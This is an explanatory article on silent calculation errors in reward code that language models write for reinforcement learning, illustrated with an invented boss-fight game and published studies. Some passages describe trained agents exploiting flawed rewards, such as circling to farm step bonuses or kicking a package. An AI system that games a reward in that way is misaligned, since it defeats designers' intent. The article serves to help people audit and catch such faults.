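# Silent calculation errors in reward code written by language models, and how to audit for them

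## What is reward code, and how do language models come to write it?

Reward code is the part of a reinforcement learning system that scores behaviour. It is usually a short, ordinary program, and training adjusts the system to make the score as high as possible. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models write reward code, and by 2026 coding agents were also revising it over many rounds. Some mistakes stop the program with an error message. A silent calculation error lets the code run and return a plausible number for the wrong quantity, such as the player's health instead of the boss's, or the fraction of health remaining rather than the fraction lost. Training on such code can look normal while it pushes the system towards the wrong target.

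### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error how to act in a game, a simulation or the physical world. At each step, the agent receives information about the current state and chooses an action, and the state changes. The game state is the set of stored values that describe a game at one moment, such as health, position and step count. Each named value is a state variable. A transition consists of the state before a step, the action taken and the state after. The reward function is the program that turns what happened in a step into a number, called the reward.

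The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A training algorithm runs the policy through many episodes, each a single play-through from start to finish, and shifts it towards actions that led to more reward. The target is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, so a small reward collected at every step can outweigh a large one collected once. Later rewards usually count for less. The algorithm multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

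G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps ahead contributes about 0.37 to the return.

For many tasks, the most faithful reward function is also the simplest, giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Such a reward is sparse, and an agent that starts out acting at random may never receive it. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) trained simulated robot hands on ten two-handed tasks with only the success signal as reward, and the average success rate was 1.4%. Designers therefore add shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. To find out whether the shaped version worked, they keep a success metric, which measures whether the task was done and is separate from the reward.

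Getting shaping reward right is slow work. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Language models could take over that work.

### A boss fight and its correct reward

The following game is an invention for purposes of illustration, and so are any errors in its code. A player character advances along a level 4,000 units long while fighting one boss. The player has at most 100 health and the boss 400. The designer writes down this reward for each step:

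reward = 1 × (boss health lost / boss maximum)
− 0.5 × (player health lost / player maximum)
+ (new furthest distance / level length)
+ 0.2, once, when boss health first falls below half
+ 1 for a win

"Health lost" means health before the step minus health after it. "New furthest distance" is the ground gained beyond the furthest point so far in the episode, so that walking back and forth earns nothing. A correct version in Python could look like this:

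```python
def reward(before, after, memory):
    boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
    player_lost = (before.player_hp - after.player_hp) / after.player_max
    new_ground = (after.furthest - before.furthest) / after.level_length

    half_bonus = 0.0
    if after.boss_hp < 0.5 * after.boss_max and not memory["half_paid"]:
        half_bonus = 0.2
        memory["half_paid"] = True

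    terms = {
        "boss": 1.0 * boss_lost,
        "player": -0.5 * player_lost,
        "distance": new_ground,
        "half": half_bonus,
        "win": 1.0 if after.won else 0.0,
    }
    return sum(terms.values()), terms
```

The `memory` dictionary lasts for one episode and starts with `half_paid` set to false. The function needs it to track whether the agent has already received the half-health bonus. A win ends the episode, so the win term counts only once.

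Take one transition. The player and the boss trade blows while the player moves forward a little.

| Term | Before | After | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss health lost | 320 | 300 | 1 × 20 / 400 | 0.05 |
| Player health lost | 80 | 75 | −0.5 × 5 / 100 | −0.025 |
| New furthest distance | 1,200 | 1,240 | 40 / 4,000 | 0.01 |
| Half-health bonus | 320 | 300 | boss still above 200 | 0 |
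| Win | no | no | fight continues | 0 |
| Reward | | | | 0.035 |

Without discounting, a player who starts at full health, covers the entire level and wins with 40 health left collects 1 − 0.3 + 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.9 over the whole episode. A player who dies after 3,000 units with the boss down to 100 health collects 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 1.2. Only 1 of the winner's 2.9 comes from winning, and the rest comes from subtractions, divisions and comparisons on state variables. The code can get any of these calculations wrong and still run without stopping.

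### What the model receives and what it returns

To write such a function, a language model needs a statement of the task and some description of the state variables. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description of a sentence or a short paragraph (for example, "To make the ant run forward as fast as possible") and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, leaving out any existing reward code. GPT-4 had to write a Python function that returned the total reward and a dictionary of its separate terms, as the boss-fight function above does. It was also forbidden to use any variable that the simulator's code did not define. That rule excludes invented names, but a model can follow it and still choose a real variable that means something else.

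Other systems give the model a summary of the environment instead of its source code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes each environment as a short set of Python classes with types and comments, and adds a list of helper functions. In some runs, the model also saw a finished reward function from a similar task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses grid-world puzzles about keys and doors. Its generated function receives the details of each transition and a few named fields: the agent's position, what it carries, a text description of the latest event, the step count and the step limit. The function also receives a memory that persists within an episode, for one-time bonuses. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) goes furthest from the code and gives the model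 only a prose description, arguing that source code is often unavailable or hard to read. The model's understanding of what a variable holds is then limited by how well the prose describes it.

### From a single prompt to an agent with a file

Automated reward design predates language models, and Li and colleagues trace it back to genetic programming in 2010. L2R (2023) was one of the first systems to use a language model for it. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one model filled in a template about the desired motion, and another turned the result into calls to hand-written reward functions. *Text2Reward* and *Eureka*, released a month apart in the autumn of 2023, let the model write free-form code.

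Xie and colleagues then showed people a video of the trained agent, collected their comments in plain language and had the model rewrite the function accordingly. Ma and colleagues automated this revision. The model proposed 16 reward functions at a time, the system trained a policy on each, and the best function went back to the model with a record of how each term and the success metric had moved during training. After five rounds, the system kept the best function from the whole search. These functions beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Language models were also editing existing reward code almost from the start. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a human-written function to improve, the result was better than either the human or the model achieved alone on every task they tried.

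*Auto MC-Reward* (2023) soon applied the idea to the game Minecraft, using one model to write the reward function and another to study failed episodes and suggest what the next version should take into account. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced training by first checking whether a revised function scored past successes above past failures.

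By 2026, language models normally write reward code by revising earlier versions. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives the model several earlier functions with their training results and prompts it to write a new one that combines their best parts. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can interpret video to watch the trained agent and report which parts of the instruction the agent failed to follow. The system, *RDA*, then prompts for a revised function inside the existing environment class, with exactly the same signature and every term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Scaling helps training, but it also makes a wrong value harder to spot by its size, because a health fraction read from the wrong character also lies between 0 and 1.

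The most advanced method uses a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. Li and colleagues give the agent a folder containing the complete environment code, which it can read but not change, a log of every earlier reward function, and a page of its own notes. The log includes each function's score, the training curve of each of its terms, and any error messages. In each round, the agent chooses what to read, writes one or more new reward files and commits them. In most rounds it is told to refine the best version so far, and in the others to start afresh. A separate program then trains a policy on each file and records the success metric, which the agent cannot change. Training takes between about 10 minutes and two hours on average, depending on the task. With a budget of 128 reward functions per task, this method reached an average success rate of 92% on the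 ten two-handed tasks, compared with 79% for *Eureka* using the same underlying model. The agent also read far more, about 177,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per function, compared with about 3,900 for *Eureka*.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also gave a stock coding agent, Codex, little more than a `reward.py` that returned zero and a read-only copy of the environment code. This is close to what happens when a developer asks a coding assistant to add a term to a game's reward file. The same approach has also been used on physical robots in *ENPIRE* (2026), where a coding agent built a camera-based reward that detects whether a zip tie is fastened. People first recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and set the required accuracy and speed. The agent then tuned the reward against those examples. It could study the failures but could not train on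 the examples.

### Crashes, miscalculations, bad objectives and exploits

A trained agent may perform badly or behave oddly because of any of several faults, and writing on reward design often doesn't distinguish between them.

Crashes are the easiest errors to find, because Python stops when, for example, the code refers to an undefined variable or multiplies matrices whose dimensions do not match. Xie and colleagues ran each generated function and returned any error message to the model for repair, which reduced the error rate from 10% to near zero. That rate counts only code that fails to run. Sun and colleagues warn that a model repairing a crash may change the original logic to make the error go away, so they prefer to discard the broken function and ask for a new one. A repair that changes the logic can turn a crash into a silent calculation error.

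Code with a silent calculation error runs but returns a result different from what the designer specified. Suppose the first term of the boss-fight reward uses the player's health and maximum health instead of the boss's. On the transition worked out above, the player lost 5 of 100 health and the boss lost 20 of 400. Both fractions are 0.05, so the faulty function still returns the correct answer, 0.035. The error appears only on steps where the fractions differ. If the boss loses 20 health and the player loses none, for example, the term returns 0 even though the player hit the boss without taking damage.

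Reward code can have a badly chosen objective even when it contains no coding mistakes. In *Auto MC-Reward*, the model's first reward function for finding diamonds computed what it was written to compute, but it didn't account for lava, so the agent could burn to death. People often make this kind of mistake too. Booth and colleagues asked 30 human experts to design rewards for a small grid world, and 53% wrote a function whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, but the algorithm added up the rewards.

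A reviewer needs a statement of intent to tell a silent calculation error from a badly chosen objective. Suppose a line in the boss-fight code adds the player's remaining health fraction at every step. If the designer asked for a reward for staying healthy, the line is correct but the objective is questionable, since an agent could collect that reward by avoiding the fight. Under the formula above, the same line is a calculation error. The boss-fight example includes a written formula because without one, a reviewer could say that the reward function looks unwise but could not check its arithmetic.

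Exploitation is something the agent does, whatever caused the fault in the reward. Wang and colleagues describe a model-written function that gave 0.02 for every step forward in a puzzle where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting the bonus, and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. This case belongs with the badly chosen objectives, because a bonus for every forward step has no obvious correct version that the model got wrong. In a subtler case, Lee and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to keep contact with a package and push it to a target. Under rewards written by people and by *Eureka* alike, it kicked or threw the package there, and the success metric counted those deliveries as successes. An agent can exploit a miscalculated reward in the same way, because training uses the number the code returns, not the formula the designer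 intended.

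## What calculation errors appear in generated reward code?

To write a reward term, a model must choose which state variables to read and what to do with them, and either choice can be wrong without stopping the program. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao et al., 2025) treats these choices as two separate problems and has the model work on them in alternate rounds. *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux et al., 2023) attributes most errors in generated code to details missing from the prompt and to hallucination, a model's tendency to invent plausible falsehoods.

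The table shows seven such errors, each applied separately to the boss-fight transition worked out earlier. The boss's health falls from 320 to 300 out of 400, the player's health falls from 80 to 75 out of 100, and the correct reward is 0.035.

| Error | Term affected | Correct value | Wrong value | Reward returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Boss health lost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
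| Level in place of a change | Boss health lost | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.735 |
| Reversed subtraction | Boss health lost | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.065 |
| Wrong denominator | Boss health lost | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.185 |
| Integer division | Boss health lost | 0.05 | 0 | −0.015 |
| Inverted comparison | Half-health bonus | 0 | 0.2 | 0.235 |
| Value carried across a reset | Boss health lost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The boss-fight game and the faulty lines of code below are invented. Few examples from real generated code have been published, and there are none for several of the seven errors.

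### Wrong entity

```python
# correct
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
# wrong
boss_lost = (before.player_hp - after.player_hp) / after.player_max
```

The wrong line correctly calculates the player's health loss. A partial version of this mistake, in which the code reads the player's health but still divides by the boss's maximum, is easier to catch. The term is then 5/400, or 0.0125, and the reward is −0.0025.

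Similar names make it easy to mistake one character's health for another's. The human-written reward in *DIAMBRA Arena* (2022), a set of fighting games for reinforcement learning, uses H for both the opponent's health and the agent's, distinguished only by an accent. In *Cultivating Game Sense for Yourself* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2025), a model that can interpret images plays commercial games such as *Black Myth: Wukong* and writes the reward functions for its own boss-fight training. The boss's health is in `boss_percentage` and the player's is in `blood_percentage`, a name that doesn't identify the character. The model's published reward function uses both variables correctly, and there seems to be no published case of a model making this mistake.

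The closest documented case is a swap between two intermediate values. For *Auto MC-Reward*, GPT-4 had to write a `sparse` function, which covers reaching the goal or dying, and a `dense` function, which covers progress along the way. The system keeps only the sign of each result and gives the sparse one ten times the weight. The prompt contained the exact line to use, and in a logged draft for the diamond task GPT-4 reversed it:

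```python
# required by the prompt
return np.sign(sparse_reward) * 1 + np.sign(dense_reward) * 0.1
# written by GPT-4
return np.sign(dense_reward) * 1 + np.sign(sparse_reward) * 0.1
```

Under the second line, one step towards a diamond gets a reward of 1 instead of 0.1. Both lines return 1.1 on the step that reaches the diamond, where both functions are positive, and −1.1 on a fatal step where both are negative. The error therefore doesn't show up in the two cases a reviewer would probably try first. The same draft gave the reward for reaching the diamond only within 1 metre of it, although the task description set the limit at 2 metres. The system's reward critic, a second model that reviews the code, flagged only a missing dictionary key. Another version of the function in the same paper has the correct weights and distance.

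### A level in place of a change

```python
# correct
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
# wrong
boss_lost = after.boss_hp / after.boss_max
```

Here the function returns 0.75 because the boss still has three quarters of its health, and it returns about the same amount on the next step, whether or not the player attacks. Games usually store current values rather than changes, so the model has to write code to calculate the change, and a request to "reward the agent based on boss health" fits either line. This is the best documented of the seven errors.

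One example comes from the *Auto MC-Reward* function for approaching a cow. The comment in GPT-4's code announces a large penalty "If the agent gets hurt", and the code beneath it is:

```python
elif health < 10:
    return -100
```

Health in this system runs from 0 to 10, so the code tests whether the agent is below full health, whereas the comment describes a test of whether it has just lost health. After a single injury, the sparse part of the reward is −1 at every step until the agent has fully healed or comes within 2 metres of the cow. A step towards the cow adds at most 0.1, which can't make up for the penalty.

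GPT-4 didn't make this mistake everywhere. Its published diamond function compares health with the value saved on the previous step, which is a correct way to detect an injury. Its function for finding trees tests a level, `health <= 3`, but the comment there is about keeping health high, so the test fits its purpose. A reader can tell the faulty test from the sound one only by the comments, which give the purpose of each line.

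Lu and colleagues print an example from an actual boss fight. Their model revises its reward function after studying the training results. The initial function measured the change in the boss's health by subtracting the value after the step from the value before it. In one revision, under a comment about the boss's health change, the model wrote:

```python
boss_health_reduction = 1 - prev_state["boss_percentage"]
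```

This expression gives the total health the boss had lost from the start of the fight through the previous step. On the worked transition it would be 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and the reward would be 0.185. Lu and colleagues present the line as the model's mistake in calculating boss health, but the model probably copied it from the human-written template it received. The template has the same expression in the branch that runs once, when the fight ends. Total loss makes sense there but is an error in code that runs at every step.

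The published fragment shows that a model wrote the wrong formula for boss health, but not what reward the agent received as a result. The next line tests a variable with a different name, `boss_health_change`, and the fragment ends before the reward amount.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) shows how large returns can become when a reward term is miscalculated. In this game, two agents compete to colour tiles and can lock some of them. The first version of the reward gave 0.05 at every step for every lock in place, when it should have rewarded only new locks. Five locks placed at step 50 added 0.05 × 5 × 200 = 50 over the rest of the episode, while a new tile added 0.1. Returns reached 10,000 in either direction. After the designers changed the term to 0.5 per new lock, returns stayed at about 30 or below. There is no indication that a language model wrote the faulty version, so this example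 is evidence about the error but not about language models.

### Reversed subtraction

```python
# correct
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
# wrong
boss_lost = (after.boss_hp - before.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
```

The wrong line penalises every hit on the boss. The mistake is easy to make because a change is normally calculated as the later value minus the earlier one, but a loss is calculated in the reverse order.

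The template that Lu and colleagues supplied uses both sign conventions, for variables with nearly the same name. `boss_health_change` is health before minus health after, so it is positive when the boss takes damage. `player_health_change` is health after minus health before, so it is negative when the player takes damage. The template then gives the model a line to complete that begins with `reward -=`. Completing it with a positive multiple of `player_health_change` would subtract a negative number and so reward the player for getting hurt. The model changed the operator and wrote `reward += 10 * player_health_change`, which has the right sign.

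Other models have probably made sign errors of this kind. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers* (2024) reports that first drafts of generated reward functions could miscalculate the distance between an agent and a boundary, and could contain "symbolic errors". This phrase most likely refers to wrong signs, because the paper also uses "symbol" for the plus or minus in `reward += ...`. The phrase is weaker evidence than a printed line of code, and the researchers deliberately planted the reversed collision penalty that the paper examines closely.

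A related mistake is to subtract in the right order but discard negative results, for instance with `max(0, before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp)`. Under the correct formula, the agent loses the 0.05 it earned for removing 20 health if the boss heals that health. If negative results are discarded, the agent keeps the 0.05 and can earn it again each time the boss heals. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a human-designed StarCraft reward, where an agent could earn reward repeatedly from shields that regenerate.

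### Wrong denominator

```python
# correct
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
# wrong
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.player_max
```

The boss loses 20 health out of 100 in both versions, so the term should be 0.2. The term keeps the right sign and still rises with damage, so the error acts like an unintended increase in its weight. Over a complete fight, the boss term adds up to 4 instead of 1, which raises the return of the winning episode described earlier from 2.9 to 5.9. The reward for winning is still 1, so its share of the return falls from about a third to about a sixth.

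A model could produce this line by copying the player's term and changing only the health variables. It could also write `/ 100` because so many games give characters 100 health, and in this game the result would be the same. The faulty total of 0.185 also matches the total from Lu and colleagues' boss-health expression, so a wrong total alone doesn't identify the mistake that caused it.

There seem to be no published examples of this error in model-written code, but human-written rewards show what the code has to get right. For battles in StarCraft, *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) divides the enemy's loss of health since the last step by the enemy's total health at the start. *DIAMBRA Arena* defines the range of health in each game as the maximum minus the minimum, because the minimum is usually, but not always, 0. Dividing by the maximum alone gives a fraction that is too small if the minimum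 is above 0 and too large if it is below 0.

### Integer division

```python
# correct
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
# wrong
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) // after.boss_max
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down to a whole number, so 20 // 400 is 0. The boss term therefore gives no reward unless a single blow takes the boss from full health to zero. Negative results also round down, so if the boss regains just 1 health, −1 // 400 is −1, a penalty as large as the reward for winning.

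The error is more likely when a model translates reward code from Python into C#, which the Unity game engine uses. In C#, dividing two integers with `/` drops the fraction, so the faulty line can look identical to the correct Python one. Python code can lose the fraction in other ways. For example, a NumPy integer array will store 0.05 as 0. A repair can also introduce the error. If a model receives an error message because the code needs an integer, it may wrap the division in `int()`, which also returns 0. This would be an example of the problem Sun and colleagues warned about, where a repair changes the code's logic.

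There appears to be no published example of model-written reward code losing fractions to integer division. *Text2Touch* (2025), which covers robot hands with a sense of touch, reports that models frequently mismatched variable types until the prompt listed every variable with its type. However, the paper mainly describes the benefit as fewer code failures, and dropping a fraction in integer division raises no error.

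### Inverted comparison

```python
# correct
if after.boss_hp < 0.5 * after.boss_max and not memory["half_paid"]:
# wrong
if after.boss_hp > 0.5 * after.boss_max and not memory["half_paid"]:
```

The bonus is meant for bringing the boss below half health, but the wrong line awards it while the boss is above half. The comparison is easy to reverse because health decreases during the fight. "More than half lost" and "less than half remaining" describe the same condition with opposite comparisons.

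The 0.235 in the table assumes that the function has not yet added the bonus, as in a test that starts with a fresh `memory`. In real play, the boss starts at 400 health and the function adds the bonus on the first step, so it later returns the correct 0.035 for the worked transition. Episode totals can also hide the error. The winner's return is still 2.9, and the player who died with the boss at 100 health still gets 1.2, because both earned the bonus. Totals change only for agents that never bring the boss below half health, which receive an unearned 0.2.

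A fully inverted comparison in model-written reward code seems to be undocumented. A milder fault appears in the *Auto MC-Reward* function for finding trees, which adds 1 if the distance to the nearest wood has fallen and subtracts 1 otherwise. According to its comment, the second branch is meant to discourage the agent from increasing the distance, but it also runs when the distance stays the same. An agent that turns on the spot to face a tree therefore loses as much from this term as one that walks away.

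### A previous value carried across a reset

```python
# correct
boss_lost = (before.boss_hp - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max

# wrong, if memory is not cleared between episodes
previous = memory.get("boss_hp", after.boss_hp)
boss_lost = (previous - after.boss_hp) / after.boss_max
memory["boss_hp"] = after.boss_hp
```

Some interfaces give the reward function only the current state, so the function has to save the boss's health for the next step. `memory.get` returns the saved value, or the current health if there is none. This works throughout the first episode. If the player then dies with the boss at 300 health and a new fight begins with the boss at 400, the saved value is still 300. The boss term on the first step is therefore (300 − 400) / 400, or −0.25, which penalizes the player in the new episode for damage dealt in the old one.

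If the function saves the player's health in the same way, it also counts the player's return from 0 to 100 health as healing on the first step. The player term becomes +0.5, and the two terms together give a reward of 0.25 before anything has happened. Every value is correct from the second step on.

*Auto MC-Reward* comes closest to a published example. GPT-4's first draft of the diamond function compared the agent's health with a saved value that did not exist on the first step, which is the missing key the critic flagged. The version printed elsewhere in the paper first checks whether a saved value exists. This check prevents the crash at the start of training, but it would not detect a value left over from an earlier episode, because that value exists. A leftover value would probably be harmless in this function, because the code penalises only a fall in health, and an agent that starts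 an episode at full health cannot be below any value left from the last one. The boss-fight code has no such protection, because the boss's health rises at every reset.

### Units, axes, codes and timing

Several other errors are variants of these seven. A variable may hold a percentage where the code expects a fraction, or the other way round. Despite its name, `boss_percentage` in the system of Lu and colleagues appears to hold a fraction, since the code compares reductions in it with 0.5 and 0.2. If generated code treated it as a percentage and divided by 100, the boss term on the worked transition would shrink to 0.0005 and the reward would turn negative, at −0.0145. If the variable instead held a percentage and the code treated it as a fraction, a drop from 80 to 75 per cent would count as 5, and the reward would be 4.985.

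Position and speed can be similarly wrong when they are measured along the wrong axis. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) inspected AI-designed robot training environments that ran but failed stricter checks. In one, which Codex designed for a simulated four-legged robot, the reward used speed along a fixed direction in the world, but the recorded speed was measured along the robot's own axes, and the design did not specify a conversion. If the code uses the recorded value directly, a robot that has turned 60 degrees off course still earns the full reward for its speed, although only half of that speed is in the right direction.

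Je-Gal and colleagues found a related ambiguity in Claude's designs for an object-lifting task. The reward measured height from the object's starting position, but the rule for ending an episode used a fixed height of −0.05, 0.25 or 0.32, depending on the run, and didn't state where height was measured from. If the table surface were at height 0, a limit of 0.25 would end the episode while the object was still resting on the table. Both faults are in the written design, and whether they become calculation errors depends on how the model fills in the missing details when it writes the code.

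Generated reward code can also use the wrong codes or names for actions and objects. Wang and colleagues found generated functions that used the wrong numbers for actions. *Auto MC-Reward* gives a possible example with names, in which a model asked to penalise contact with lava writes "magma" instead. Searching the nearby blocks for "magma" causes no error, but the penalty never applies. The name looks valid because Minecraft has a magma block.

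The code may also read the right variable at the wrong moment. The end-of-fight branch in Lu and colleagues' template uses the boss's health from before the last step, so it misses any damage done on that step. The model kept this line in its own function, which gives 150 if the boss has lost at least half its health and 75 if it has lost at least a fifth. If the last step lowers the boss's health from 55 to 45 per cent, the function gives 75 instead of 150. This may have been deliberate, because the system reads health bars from the screen and a death screen could hide them. Reading the earlier state has a larger effect in the boss-fight code. If the win term reads `before.won` instead of `after.won`, the function never rewards a win, because the winning step is the last of the episode, and the winner's return falls from 2.9 to 1.9.

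Finally, maximum health can change during play. Suppose the player has 75 health out of 100 and picks up an item that raises the maximum to 125. A function that subtracts one health fraction from the other will record a drop from 0.75 to 0.6 and impose a penalty of 0.075, although the player has lost no health. The correct boss-fight function subtracts the health values before dividing, so it returns 0 for this step.

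## How often do language models make these errors, and what changes the rate?

There seems to be no published figure for how often language models make silent calculation errors in reward code, such as reading the wrong variable. Researchers have counted crashes, which leave a record. They have also described how models misread the interface (the actions and state variables available to the reward function) and measured how well agents perform under generated rewards. These results still show what makes generated code more or less reliable.

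### Crash rates

Sun and colleagues counted crashes in reward code for 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. They compared their own system, CARD, with three earlier ones, using the same late-2023 version of GPT-4 for all four.

| Method | What the model writes | Crash rate | Lowest and highest rate on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | Coefficients for ready-made functions | 6% | 0% and 31% |
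| CARD | A whole function, then two revisions | 12% | 0% and 57% |
| *Eureka* | Whole functions, 16 at a time, over several rounds | 17% | 5% and 32% |
| *Text2Reward* | A whole function in one attempt | 48% | 25% and 88% |

L2R crashes least because the model writes the least code. Sun and colleagues split an expert-written reward for each task into separate functions, and the model only had to choose a weight for each. In the boss-fight game, this would mean giving the model finished functions for boss damage and player damage and asking it for the weights 1 and −0.5. The model would never handle health values, so it couldn't subtract them in the wrong order. It could still give a weight the wrong sign, and any mistake in the finished functions would remain. Having the model choose only the weights therefore probably reduces silent errors too, but the comparison covered only crashes.

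*Text2Reward* requires the model to choose the variables, write the calculation and return the result in the required format. Sun and colleagues read the failed functions and found that GPT-4 often used undefined variables or didn't follow the template.

Small differences in the table mean little. The L2R and *Text2Reward* rates come from 16 functions per task, but CARD's sample was probably much smaller. CARD had no crashes on eight tasks and crash rates of 25%, 25%, 40% and 57% on the other four. Those rates match one, one, two and four failures on tasks that each needed three working functions, which would make 44 attempts across all 12 tasks. The rates also depend on the model and the tasks. Xie and colleagues reported a rate of 10% for *Text2Reward* with an earlier version of GPT-4.

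A lower crash rate does not necessarily mean fewer silent errors, because a model that never refers to undefined variables can still use the wrong defined one.

### Listing names and types

The number of variables also matters. *Text2Touch* first applied the prompt from *Eureka*, whose original examples had about 10 variables, to a robot hand with more than 70. The models often wrote invalid syntax and mismatched variable types. The prompt showed only a generic function signature, the line that names a function's inputs. The researchers report that replacing it with the full list of names and types "greatly decreased code failures".

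The share of functions that ran also varied widely between models. It was 45% for Llama 3.1 405B, 63% for GPT-4o and 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but 92% for o3-mini and 93% for DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained to reason at length before answering. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that a function can run and still work poorly. With the best prompt, agents trained on GPT-4o's rewards achieved more than one of the small target rotations in 84% of episodes, compared with 16% for agents trained on DeepSeek-R1's rewards, even though far more of DeepSeek-R1's code ran.

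A list of names and types can't prevent every mix-up. The signature in *Text2Touch* includes `obj_base_pos`, `obj_pos_handframe` and `obj_pos_centered`, which hold the object's position measured from different origins. All three have the same type, so Python would accept any of them in place of another.

### Misread interfaces

The most informative recent study is by Wang and colleagues, who looked for recurring faults in generated rewards. They used nine grid puzzles from MiniGrid and four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, two that involve reaching for a target and two that involve running or hopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward functions, and PPO, a standard training algorithm, trained the agents. Most conditions had ten runs, each with its own generated function and its own random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. A smaller experiment added Claude Opus 5 and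 DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of the puzzles.

The two common faults in the audit were misunderstanding the interface and reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the agent that walked in circles. A third fault, shaping rewards that were too small to guide the agent, was rarer and harder to identify. The audit was qualitative and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often each fault occurred.

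Misread interfaces are the closest match to silent calculation errors. MiniGrid numbers both its actions (0 for turning left, 1 for turning right, 2 for moving forward) and the directions the agent can face (0 for right, 1 for down, 2 for left, 3 for up). The models sometimes mistook action numbers for direction numbers. A function that checks for action 2 to reward moving left would reward every forward step, whichever way the agent was facing, without crashing.

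Other functions read fields that the interface did not document, which can also fail silently. The functions that Wang and colleagues print use calls such as `info.get("event_text", "")`, which return the second argument, here an empty string, if the field does not exist. A bonus that depends on a misnamed field would never be added to the reward.

These faults occurred with a basic prompt that only summarised the interface. For the smaller experiment, the researchers wrote a full description covering all seven actions, the meaning of each number in the agent's view, and every field the function could rely on. They checked that each accepted function had valid syntax and used no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers. All the first and revised versions passed.

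The full description probably made the difference, but the experiment can't show how much it helped, because there is no count of misread interfaces under the basic prompt and the new prompt also contained warnings about repeated rewards, action meanings and weak shaping. With the new prompt, average success for Haiku's first attempts rose from 58% to 79% on DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door puzzle, and from 31% to 52% on KeyCorridor, which adds a search along a corridor. Success varied so much between functions that the true gain could be much larger or smaller.

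Giving the model more information did not always help. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the text description of the latest event from both the prompt and the data available to the function. With up to three rounds of revision, success rose from 55% to 87% on KeyCorridor but fell by about two percentage points on DoorKey-8×8. A possible reason for the improvement, based on the generated code, is that event descriptions could lead the model to write overly specific conditions. Each figure comes from only five runs, and the KeyCorridor results with event text varied widely.

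### What a passed check leaves open

In the smaller experiment, the checks accepted all 156 functions from Haiku and Opus 5. They accepted 80 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and rejected 29 of its attempts (27%). In 14 of the rejected attempts, the program could not find a function in the model's answer. Another 11 imported modules, which the prompt had forbidden, three returned the wrong kind of result, and one used an undefined name. The checks did not test whether a function computed the right quantity.

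Such a check compares the code with the interface, which doesn't specify what the designer wants. If the code uses `player_hp` where the designer meant `boss_hp`, the check would miss the error because `player_hp` exists and holds a number. All seven faulty versions of the boss-fight reward would pass, since they use real variables and return ordinary numbers.

A function printed in *Text2Touch* shows the same problem in real generated code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote it as one step in a search, with notes explaining its changes, and a policy trained on it without a crash. The function measures how far the object's orientation is from the goal as

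o = 1 − |cos(θ/2)|

where θ is the angle between them. It counts the orientation as close enough if o is below 0.2, a limit that the model's notes describe as about 11.5 degrees. That would be correct if o were an angle in radians. With this formula, a value of 0.2 corresponds to about 74 degrees, and the limit for 11.5 degrees would be about 0.005.

The same function has a sign error. When the object is not yet close enough to the goal, it calculates a partial bonus:

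bonus = 10 × B × (1 − p/0.05) × (1 − o/0.2)

Here p is the distance to the goal and B is a success bonus supplied by the environment. According to the notes, the bonus should grow with accuracy. But if both errors exceed their limits, both brackets are negative, so their product is positive. With p at 0.15 and o at 0.6, each bracket equals −2 and the bonus is 40B, more than the 35B the function gives for being close enough in both respects. The effect on training depends on when the environment sets B above zero, which was deliberately left out of the prompt.

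The function may also read the wrong variables. It calculates p from the positions of the object and the goal, but the environment's code first subtracts a separate offset from each. The two methods give the same p only if the offsets are equal.

Counting silent errors requires a correct answer to compare with. *SemOPT* (2026) has one for a related task, in which models turn written problems into code for an optimisation solver. It treats code that runs but misrepresents the problem as a separate class of failure. Each training problem comes with a known best value, which helps to identify faulty programs. Because ordinary sampling misses the rarer errors, the researchers also plant errors in correct programs and keep the programs that still run. Reward code seldom comes with a reference answer, so to count its silent errors, someone would have to write down the intended formula for each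 task and compare it with the code.

### How much depends on the function

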